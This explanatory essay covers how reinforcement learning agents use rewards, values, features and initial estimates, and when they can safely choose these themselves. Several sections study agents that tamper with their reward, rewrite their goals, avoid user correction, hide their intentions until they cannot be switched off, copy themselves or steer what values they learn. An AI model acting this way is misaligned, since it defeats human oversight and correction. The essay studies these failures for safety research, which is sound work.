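# How learning agents can safely choose their own features and initial value estimates

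## Rewards, values, features and initial estimates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after every step. A robot that collects empty cans might receive 1 for each can and a large negative number whenever its battery runs flat. Most agents also keep a running forecast of future reward and use it to choose their actions. To make the forecast, an agent needs features, which are numbers that describe its situation, and some initial estimates.

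Engineers have usually supplied all of this by hand, along with any side predictions they wanted the agent to learn. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's main textbook, lists among its open problems how agents could learn their own features and choose their own prediction tasks. Such an agent would depend less on what its designers foresaw, but it could also go wrong in more ways they hadn't expected. How much of the work it can safely take over depends on what each piece does, so the pieces first need exact definitions.

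### The goal and the forecast

At each time step t the agent is in a state Sₜ, which stands for whatever information it has about its surroundings. It takes an action Aₜ, and then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the return as large as possible on average, where the return is a discounted sum of rewards:

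Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. A policy's value function gives the average return from each state, vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]. Its action-value function, qπ(s, a), gives the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that.

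A state's value is a prediction of the reward that will follow from it, so it can differ from the immediate reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one cell gives a reward of 10, but the cell's value is only 8.8, because the agent lands next to the edge and will probably bump into it. Leaving another cell gives a reward of 5, and the cell's value is 5.3, because the agent's prospects are better where it lands. A sensible agent chooses its actions by value. Sutton and Barto nevertheless call rewards primary and values secondary, because without rewards there would be nothing for values to predict.

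### Learning from one step at a time

Few interesting problems leave room for a separate estimate for every state. The agent therefore computes a list of features x(s) for each state and multiplies each feature by a weight. The sum is its estimate, w·x(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …, and because it is a weighted sum, this is a linear value function. Learning means adjusting the weights. Temporal-difference learning does so after every step:

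δ = R + γ w·x(S′) − w·x(S)

w ← w + α δ x(S)

Here S′ is the state after S, and the step size α is a small positive number. The temporal-difference error δ is the difference between the old estimate for S and a slightly better informed one that includes one real reward. Multiplying by x(S) means that the update changes only the weights whose features are non-zero in S.

In a small example, three states, A, B and C, lie in a row, with an exit after C. The agent always moves forward, and its only reward is 1, received on leaving C. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. The agent has two features, x₁, which is 1 in A and B and 0 in C, and x₂, which is 1 only in C. Both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the value at the exit is 0 by definition.

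| Run | Step | Temporal-difference error | w₁ afterwards | w₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B to C | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | C to exit | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B to C | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| 2 | C to exit | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

In the second run, the estimate for B rises at the step from B to C, before the agent reaches the reward, because the update uses the current estimate for C. Updating one estimate from another instead of waiting for the final outcome is called bootstrapping. It lets an agent learn during a task that never ends, and in practice it has usually been faster than waiting. The step from B to C also raises the estimate for A to 0.225, since A and B share a feature.

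Bootstrapping can make the final estimates less accurate than the features allow. If the runs continue and the step size shrinks gradually, w₂ settles at 1 and w₁ at 0.9/1.1, or about 0.818. The best single estimate for A and B is 0.855, halfway between their true values. For tasks without an end, Sutton and Barto show that the resulting mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow. That factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the bound can be loose. It also holds only when the agent learns about the policy it is following.

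### Where a choice enters

The two features in this example are a rather poor choice, because no setting of the weights can give A and B different values. At least one of those two estimates will be off by 0.045 or more however long the agent trains. With two other features, a constant 1 and the agent's position (0, 1 or 2), the best weights bring all three estimates within 0.004 of the true values. Sutton and Barto describe a more practical case, in which an agent must keep a pole balanced on a cart. A fast swing is bad if the pole is already leaning far over and good if the pole is coming back upright. A linear value function with separate features for angle and speed cannot represent this, so it also needs a feature for their combination.

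The initial weights were also a choice. If w₂ had started at 1 instead of 0, the estimate for B after the first run would have been 0.45 instead of 0. Sutton and Barto suggest supplying prior knowledge about the values as a guess v₀(s), which is added to the weighted sum while the weights themselves still start at zero. They do not promise that this speeds up learning. If the features can express the guess, later learning can cancel it completely. Initial values can also affect which actions the agent tries, and optimistic initialisation uses this effect by starting the estimates above the true values.

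If the signal is 1 for every step instead of the reward, the same update will predict the discounted number of steps to the exit: 2.71 from A, 1.9 from B and 1 from C, provided the features distinguish the three.

The last choice is where the reward comes from. The 1 at the exit is an external reward if it comes from a switch on the door that the agent cannot set, and a self-supplied reward if it comes from the agent's own judgement that it has reached the exit. R is a number in both cases, and the update is the same. Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be something the agent cannot change at will. They draw this boundary at the limit of the agent's control, so a robot's reward can be external even if the robot carries the circuit that computes it.

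Rewards inside the agent are nevertheless common in research on agents that learn reusable skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the environment's reward from an "option reward", which belongs to a single skill and is internal to the agent. An agent can train a skill with its own reward without changing the main task, but replacing the environment's reward with its own does change the task.

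Experience corrects a wrong initial estimate more easily than a wrong reward. Suppose w₂ starts at 5 by accident. Each exit moves it closer to the true value, to 3, then 2, then 1.5. Now suppose the weights start at zero but the door switch wrongly gives a reward of 5. The weight climbs to 5 and stays there, the errors shrink to zero, and nothing in later experience shows that the number is wrong. This is a strong reason to give the agent control of its estimates before its rewards. However, experience corrects an estimate only where the agent goes, and an estimate that is much too low can keep the agent away.

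### Many forecasts from one stream of experience

A general value function extends the forecast to any signal. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define one by four ingredients. The cumulant c is the signal to add up in place of reward. The policy π is the way of behaving that the forecast assumes. A stopping function β gives the probability, in each state, that the sum stops there, and a stopping value z is a final amount added at that moment. If the sum stops at step k, the general value function is

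v(s) = E[c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᵏ⁻¹c(Sₖ) + γᵏ⁻¹z(Sₖ) | S₀ = s]

The ordinary value function is the special case in which the cumulant is the reward and the sum never stops early. Stopping ends only the sum; the agent itself carries on. In the three-state chain, let the cumulant be the reward, and let the sum stop at C with a stopping value of 2. The forecast is then 2 from B and 1.8 from A, although the main task is worth only 0.9 and 0.81 from those states. The learning rule barely changes, with an error of

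δ = c + βz + γ(1 − β)v(S′) − v(S)

where c, β and z all refer to the new state.

An option is a policy combined with a stopping function, which determines when to stop following the policy. Sutton and colleagues treat the cumulant and the stopping value as defining a subtask, and the option as a candidate solution. An agent that picks its own cumulants and stopping values is therefore setting its own goals, at least small ones. In 2018, Sutton and Barto wrote that people chose the cumulant, policy and stopping rule by hand, and that this choice should be automated.

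Each of an agent's many such forecasts may assume a different policy, but the agent can follow only one policy at a time. Off-policy learning lets it learn about a target policy π from experience produced by a different behaviour policy b, usually by multiplying each update by the ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s). The ratio is four if the target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes a quarter of the time, and zero if the target policy would never take the action. The behaviour policy must at least occasionally take every action that the target policy might take. Sutton and Barto regard off-policy learning as convenient for an agent with a single task, but essential for one that learns many things in parallel.

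Forecasts affect behaviour most directly in actor–critic methods. There the agent has two learning parts: an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which learns the value function. After each action the critic's temporal-difference error δ adjusts the actor's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α′ δ ∇ ln π(A|S, θ)

where α′ is the actor's own step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. A positive error therefore encourages that action and a negative one discourages it. A critic with poor features or badly chosen initial values will sometimes get the sign wrong, and the actor will learn accordingly.

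### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a learning agent safe may mean that its estimates are stable, that it does little harm while it learns, or that it ends up pursuing what its designers intended. An agent can meet any two of these criteria without meeting the third.

Stability is the narrowest of the three, and requires that the estimates settle or at least stay within bounds. Sutton and Barto give an example with one weight, w, and two states. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimates are w and 2w. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose w starts at 10, the step size is 0.1 and γ is close to 1. When the agent moves from the first state to the second, the estimate rises from 10 to 20, so the update raises w to nearly 11. The second state's estimate is then nearly 22, which makes the next error larger. Off-policy learning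 can repeat this update forever without the updates elsewhere that would keep w from growing. If a well-tested controller does the driving and the agent only forecasts, this divergence makes the forecasts useless, even though nobody gets hurt and the reward is correct.

An agent can come to harm during learning even when its value estimates are correct. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent makes a random move one time in ten to explore. With Q-learning, an off-policy method that learns the values of the best possible policy, the agent correctly learned that the best path runs along the edge, but it sometimes fell because it was still making random moves. With Sarsa, which learns the values of the policy in use, including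 its random moves, the agent took a longer path further from the edge and collected more reward during training. Gradually removing the random moves would eventually bring both methods to the best path, but if the cliff were real, falls during training would still do harm.

An agent can fail to do what its designers intended even when its learning is stable and its behavior is harmless. For example, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Wireheading, in which an agent raises its measured reward by controlling the measurement, is a more extreme failure of the same kind. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding the chess program only for winning and putting any hints about how to win into its initial policy or initial value function, where the results of later games can still correct a bad hint.

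## Deciding which parts of the objective the agent may set

Under Sutton and Barto's advice about the chess program, people decide what counts as success, and the agent may revise its estimates of how to achieve it. Other researchers would also let the agent, or a learning process attached to it, set part of the reward. Proposals range from a completely fixed objective to one that the agent can rewrite.

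### Four divisions of labour

In Sutton's research programme, the reward is fixed and comes from outside the agent, while the agent sets its own subgoals. A subgoal might be to reach a state in which some feature has a high value, and the agent learns an option for getting there. The agent has to find its own subgoals because designers can't list every useful one in advance for a large and unfamiliar world. Sutton's OaK architecture is a design for a complete agent of this kind, and Oak Lab, founded in July 2026, also works on agents that set their own subgoals under a fixed external reward. A bad subgoal wastes time and computation, but the damage is limited because the agent still judges each option by the external reward it brings and can stop using those that bring little.

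Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed a different division in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), and developed it with Sorg a year later. The designer supplies an outer measure of success, and a search finds the inner reward that makes a learning agent do best by that measure. Suppose the outer measure for the can-collecting robot is the number of cans it delivers in a month. The search might train one copy of the robot with a reward for cans alone and another with an extra reward for entering new rooms, then keep the reward that led to more cans. The best inner reward can differ from the outer measure because the robot has little time to learn and a limited ability to plan. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that inner rewards found this way often include intermediate goals because these speed up learning. Evolutionary biologists often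 give a similar explanation for the desires for food and play, which serve genetic fitness only indirectly.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, would let users steer the reward. Human raters usually judge an agent's answer or plan before anyone sees its consequences. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's report that a cake tasted good. No single signal would suit every request, so a neural network would select and combine them, computing the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user was unhappy with the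 results, that feedback would adjust the network.

Silver and Sutton describe this as two-level optimisation, with user feedback at the top and grounded signals below, so that a little human data could guide a lot of autonomous learning. They add in a footnote that the feedback can also be seen as the agent's single overall reward, which it maximises by constructing an inner reward. Seen this way, the plan resembles that of Singh and colleagues, with the user's satisfaction as the outer measure. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has taken the essay as its guide, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

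The post *Free agents* goes further than any of these. Its agent starts with an evaluation of what is good and bad, then revises it by reasoning. Such an agent could in principle notice and drop a mistake in the goals its designers gave it, which an agent with a fixed reward cannot do. But experience of reward does not correct this evaluation as it does an initial value estimate. The agent can check the evaluation only by reasoning, and it still holds the evaluation while it reasons.

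### The dispute over user-steered rewards

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents the goals their designers intend, thinks Silver and Sutton's plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with them that powerful future AI will learn mainly from experience, but he expects the rewards they propose to produce agents that are indifferent to people and cooperate only while it serves their own goals.

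An agent rewarded for a user's recorded steps could raise the count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and a much more capable agent could force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding user feedback to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that can deceive or threaten the user can improve the feedback too.

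Silver had anticipated part of this in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. Silver discusses the thought experiment in which a system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He says that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would pick up people's distress and change its mix of signals before that happened. He also says that he doesn't claim to have the answers, and that making such a system safe will take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that distress is one more signal, which an agent could reduce by changing the people or the way it measures them.

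Byrnes doesn't think the two-level design helps either. Suppose the upper level picks the weights on 100 different signals. If every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour in a very capable agent, it makes no difference how cleverly the upper level picks. Byrnes supports this premise with examples but has not proved it for every set of weights.

Much of the disagreement is about how long people will be able to correct the reward. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. The method would fail once an agent could plan well enough to avoid correction, for instance by hiding its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

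The critic, which is the agent's learned value function, makes this worse because the agent uses it to judge a new plan and receives the actual reward only after carrying the plan out. That is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or to edit its own reward function. Byrnes compares this to people avoiding an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people even take medicine that stops a drug from being rewarding.

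Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, but wrote that nobody yet had a plan that gave strong reason to trust the resulting agent. His worst cases are hypothetical and assume agents that plan much better in the real world than those of 2025 did. They still point to a real weakness in the proposal, which is that the agent can change the world through which it receives the feedback that should correct the reward.

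### When an agent can rewrite its own goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when an agent would edit its own goal. In the paper's model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. In the special case of reward, the score is the latest reward received. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's freedom by letting the agent make any change to itself at any time. If an agent with that much freedom leaves its goal alone, one with less freedom should too.

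Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent finds a bug that lets it enter a command instead of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent will use the command depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 at every step. The total is then 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + …, which comes to 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The rewritten goal gives 1 at every step whatever happens, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After the rewrite the agent has no reason to play well, so suppose that it earns 0 by the original goal. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

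| Agent | How it scores the future | Honest play | Rewriting the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will hold at each step | 6 | 10 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its current goal, predicting how its behaviour would change | 6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent is indifferent between the two choices, so it could run the command by accident. If it does, it will earn 0 by the original goal instead of the 6 it forecast. The realistic agent can predict that its future self would record a score of 10, but it doesn't use that score to make its decision.

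Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. They prove the "if" by contradiction. Suppose a realistic agent that has chosen optimally so far adopts a new policy that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has strictly lower value than the old one, and an optimal agent would not have adopted it. For the "only if", they show that hedonistic and ignorant agents can perform arbitrarily badly on the original goal while remaining optimal by their own calculations, although an ignorant agent might, by luck, never damage itself.

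Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent would not choose to change its utility function, but he assumed that the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. That assumption alone protects even the ignorant agent, because its two options tie at 6. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, but the realistic agent still makes only harmless changes.

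The result still allows ordinary learning. Sarsa and Q-learning change their estimates at every step, but Everitt and colleagues don't count this as self-modification, because the rule that turns past experience into actions stays the same. By the same reasoning, an agent whose fixed program builds new features or chooses initial values isn't modifying itself in their sense. It can revise its features and value estimates while keeping the same goal.

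However, the theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally from the start and knows what each modification would do. Under these assumptions, the agent keeps its original goal even if that goal is bad. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone but alters the chess program to report a win after every move.

Hibbard's main proposal addresses this kind of cheating by computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, a switch takes a new random setting every fourth step, and the agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the setting. The agent can replace its view of the switch with observations of its own choosing. If it keeps watching the real switch, it can be certain of the setting on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it scores 0.875 on average.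 If it watches its own false observations, it loses track of the switch and its average score falls to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching the real switch. Hibbard showed this for two small examples and gave no general proof. The agent has no such reason in a completely predictable world, because once it has learned that world perfectly, it no longer needs to look at it.

Hibbard's approach also makes the objective depend on how the agent represents the world. The designer must describe the goal in advance, for example as John Smith being healthy, and the description must match something in a model that the agent learns later. Hibbard accepts that it may match nothing. An agent that chooses its own features would therefore have some influence over what its goal refers to, even if it could never change the reward.

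### The price of a protected goal

An agent that protects its goal will also protect a mistaken goal. Suppose the designers find an error and want to install a corrected goal, and that an agent with the corrected goal would earn only 0.2 per step, measured by the old goal. By that same measure, the realistic agent expects a total of 6 if it avoids the correction and 2 if it accepts it. It would therefore give up any amount of reward below 4 to avoid being corrected.

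Everitt and colleagues describe two related problems. If the designers want a realistic agent to learn its goal gradually, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. If they make it explore, it may remove the exploration, because exploring usually lowers the score it expects. Removing exploration would be especially harmful in an agent that chose its own initial value estimates, since it needs to explore to find the errors in them.

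Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent need not resist correction. They studied current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent scores possible futures with the reward function it has now. If people later change the reward function, the agent's plans change too, so it might spend an hour pushing rocks into an area and the next hour clearing them out. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, and its designers can choose whether it accounts for this inconsistency when it plans.

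A small grid world with rocks, diamonds and a goal area illustrates the difference. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

An ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward it receives, changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, and then collects both. A time-inconsistency-considering agent, which is another name for the realistic agent, foresees that the user's correction would stop it from collecting rocks, so it avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. A time-inconsistency-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep pursuing its current reward even if the settings changed, so it has no reason to avoid the user or step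 on the tiles. The user corrects it on its way, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

The last of these agents forecasts in the same way as the ignorant agent of the 2016 model. In the earlier example, it would expect 6 with or without the correction, so it would give up nothing to prevent the correction. This indifference is an advantage when people need to correct the agent, although it is a defect when the agent might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

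The choice of learning algorithm may already determine whether an agent takes time inconsistency into account. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally do so, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally ignore it. In the cliff example, Sarsa kept the agent safer because its estimates accounted for what the agent would actually do later. Here, accounting for later behavior could give an agent a reason to avoid correction.

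However, an indifferent agent won't go out of its way to be corrected. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there. Its indifference also depends on assumptions, including that the reward function cannot affect the world directly. If other agents could read the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

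Designers can give an agent a reason to seek correction by having it treat the intended reward as unknown and the user's messages as evidence about it. In the grid world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can. But the designers must tell it how the messages relate to the intended reward, because it never observes that reward and so can't learn the relation. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept. It might also question users more forcefully than they would like.

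Another design uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the user. But it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

### Agents that learn their own values

An agent that revises its values by reasoning, as in *Free agents*, has the further difficulty that its present values affect how it learns new ones. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example. An agent thinks that baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts.

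Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values, so that each cake or death counts for 0.5. If it asks, half the time it will bake one cake, worth 0.5, and half the time it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

The agent does better if it judges each possible future by the values it would hold there. Asking is then equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, an average of 2, while not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it again chooses not to ask.

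An agent that judges the future by its current goal has no reason to rewrite that goal, but it has a reason not to learn a better one. An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have then is willing to learn, but it may try to steer what it learns. Armstrong would prevent this steering by requiring that no action change, on average, the probability the agent assigns to a given set of values being correct. For example, an agent that can already predict it will come to value cakes should value them now.

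This must hold even after the agent accounts for any other fact. Otherwise, an agent that expected to hear that the harder option was right could still gain by avoiding the news, even though the news favours neither cakes nor deaths. Armstrong does not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and thinks the condition may be too strict to be useful.

He therefore offers a simpler method, which makes the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When people replace an old goal u with a new goal v, the agent also receives a fixed adjustment:

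new total = v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

If the old goal was worth 6 and the new one is worth 10, the agent subtracts 10 and adds 6. It expects 6 whether or not the change happens, so it gains nothing by blocking or causing the change. Before the change, however, it would give up any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain under its present goal. It might also neglect the machinery that updates its goals, or build helpers that lack it. Someone still has to decide which changes are legitimate. Armstrong thinks the much bigger part of the problem is getting the agent to arrive at values that are good for people.

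### When value estimates become rewards

Even without this self-modification, an agent could spoil its objective by rewarding itself for being in states that it values highly. Marklund and colleagues show that this can lead to the worst possible result, even though a high value means that plenty of reward is likely to follow.

Their model has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches a halfway state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent's task is to maximize its average reward per step.

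With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, for example, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. An agent that stays in the halfway state earns −1 a step, and no policy does worse. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 5 for the halfway state instead of −1. By that measure, staying there earns 5 a step, while completing the cycle earns only 105/102, or about 1.03 a step. The agent will stay in the halfway state and never reach the goal again.

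Marklund and colleagues are particularly interested in faulty rewards that mix the true reward r with the value V of each state:

faulty reward = (1 − β) r + β V

Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. Because the task never ends, V measures how much more reward than average will follow from a state. With the numbers above, V is about −1.9 in the common state, 95.1 in the halfway state and 97.1 at the goal. A β of just over 0.02 is enough to make the agent stay in the halfway state. At 0.03, staying there scores about 1.88 per step, while completing the cycle scores about 0.94. They prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

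Conflation can easily arise when an agent learns its reward function from people. In a common method, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The algorithm assumes that they compare only the rewards within the clips, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and there is unlimited data, the algorithm can learn V plus a constant instead of the reward.

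Something similar seems to have happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, and the learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder. The agent then stayed on the top rung and never finished the level. As in the three-state model, it could repeatedly collect the faulty reward for a means to the goal but could reach the goal only once.

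An agent that used its own value estimates as its reward would have a β of 1. V already includes future reward, so an agent that collects V at every step counts the same future reward repeatedly. In the example above, the agent would score 95.1 a step for staying halfway and an average of 0 for completing the cycle. More accurate estimates would not fix this, because Marklund and colleagues' proof for this case uses the exact values.

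The theorems about bad behaviour apply only to the three-state model, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in states with low reward but high value. They imagine an AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its learned reward favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

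An agent can use value estimates as guidance in safer ways. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that extra rewards for changes in estimated value from one state to the next do not change which policies are best. In the three-state model, an agent that stayed halfway would receive nothing extra, because the value would not change. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied rewards based on how good an action is compared with the best one available. These also leave the best policies unchanged if the comparison is exact, but agents did poorly in tests when it was approximate.

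Sutton's kind of subgoal avoids the problem in another way. The agent could set a subgoal of reaching the halfway state, with a stopping value of 95.1. This value would count once, in training the option, and would never be added to the main reward. The option would stop when the agent reached the halfway state, and the agent would then choose its next action by external reward, which is −1 for every step it stays and 100 for moving on to the goal.

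## How an agent builds, ranks and discards features

An agent can change its features while its reward stays fixed, but it needs a source of candidate features and a way to rank them. It also has to add and remove features while relying on the estimates built from them. These choices can also affect its later behavior, since it may turn some features into subgoals.

### Scoring a complete description

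A robot's camera supplies far more detail than the robot needs to predict its reward. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) proposed an automatic way to choose which details to keep. His agent looks for a map, Φ, that assigns every history of observations, actions and rewards to one of a limited number of states. A good map gives two histories the same state if the difference between them doesn't matter for future reward. Each state serves as a feature that is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise.

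Hutter scores a map by how many bits it takes to write down what happened, treating the agent's actions as known:

Cost(Φ) = bits for the states + bits for the rewards, given the states + bits for Φ itself

A map with a single state makes the first term zero, but the rewards may then look random and need a long code. If a map instead gives every history its own state, no state ever recurs and the agent can't learn from its past. The map with the lowest total lies somewhere between these extremes.

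Hutter counts the bits using a standard result. A sequence of n symbols of m different kinds needs about nH + ½(m − 1) log₂ n bits, where H is the entropy, or the average number of bits per symbol at the observed frequencies. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the frequencies themselves. Each extra state adds frequencies to record, so it is worth including only if it saves more bits than it adds.

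In his small example, the agent sees a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, at every step. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. Hutter compares maps that keep only the last few flips, and his formulas give these totals:

| Flips kept | States | Bits after 20 steps | Bits after 100 steps | Bits after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 46 | 210 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 53 | 223 | 2,036 |
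| 2 | 4 | 48 | 156 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 73 | 246 | 1,279 |

Two flips determine the reward exactly, so the map that keeps them easily scores best with enough data. After only 20 steps, a map that keeps no flips scores slightly better, because the agent hasn't seen enough to justify four states.

The agent searches for a good map by trial and error. It picks a state at random and tries either splitting it in two or merging it with another. It keeps any change that shortens the code length. It also keeps a change that adds d bits with probability 2⁻ᵈ, so it accepts three extra bits one time in eight. This helps it move on from maps that no single split or merge would improve. After a split, both new states can start with the old state's value estimate, and after a merge, the new state can start with the average of the two old estimates.

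Scoring a map from scratch takes at most about |S|²|A||R| operations, where |S|, |A| and |R| are the numbers of states, actions and possible rewards. With 100 states, 4 actions and 3 rewards, that is 120,000 operations. After a single split or merge, the agent can update the score in about 1,200 operations.

Hutter does not prove that the search will find the best map, and he lists better search methods as an open problem. He also worries that the criterion penalises large sets of states too heavily, since the agent ultimately needs only to predict rewards. He derives a second version that counts bits for the rewards but not for the states, and leaves open whether it is the right criterion. Both versions depend completely on reward, so if the reward has been 0 at every step so far, the best-scoring map has one state, however much the agent's observations vary.

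### Adding combinations where errors pile up

*Online Discovery of Feature Dependencies* (Geramifard, 2011) describes incremental feature dependency discovery (iFDD), which starts with binary features and combines them. At every step, the agent treats the conjunction of each pair of features that are on together as a candidate, and adds the size of the current temporal-difference error to that candidate's running total. When the total passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a feature.

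Suppose a drone has one feature for low fuel, with a weight of −2, and another for being far from base, with a weight of −3. When both are on, the estimate is −5, but the true value is much lower because the drone is likely to run out of fuel. If the error is about 20 on each visit and the agent adds a feature for the conjunction once the total error exceeds 100, it does so on the sixth visit.

The new feature starts with a weight of −5, the sum of its parents' weights. The parents switch off wherever the conjunction is on, so adding the feature leaves the estimate at −5. From then on, errors in these states change only the new weight. The agent can learn that low fuel far from base is a disaster without making its estimate for low fuel near base too low.

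Geramifard (2012), in *Practical Reinforcement Learning Using Representation Learning and Safe Exploration*, proves that iFDD with temporal-difference learning will, with probability one, either reach zero error everywhere or discover every possible conjunction. The proof assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps bringing it back to every state. If errors remain and some pair of features is still uncombined, bootstrapping spreads those errors to the states where both features are on. The pair's accumulated error then grows without limit, so it must eventually pass the threshold.

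In the fully expanded case, every combination of initial features that occurs has its own weight. The final estimates are then as good as the initial features allow, up to the factor of 1/(1 − γ) that also limits learning with fixed features. If fuel isn't among the initial features, no conjunction of those features can make up for its absence.

How well iFDD works can depend on how an engineer divides up a measurement. In a pendulum-balancing task, Geramifard found that it did well when he divided the angle and the speed into two equal ranges each, but poorly when he used three. With two ranges, the boundary was in the middle, so the agent could tell which way the pendulum was leaning. He therefore developed a variant that also splits initial features where errors persist. When it splits a feature, it deletes any conjunctions that depended on that feature, whereas basic iFDD never deletes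 anything.

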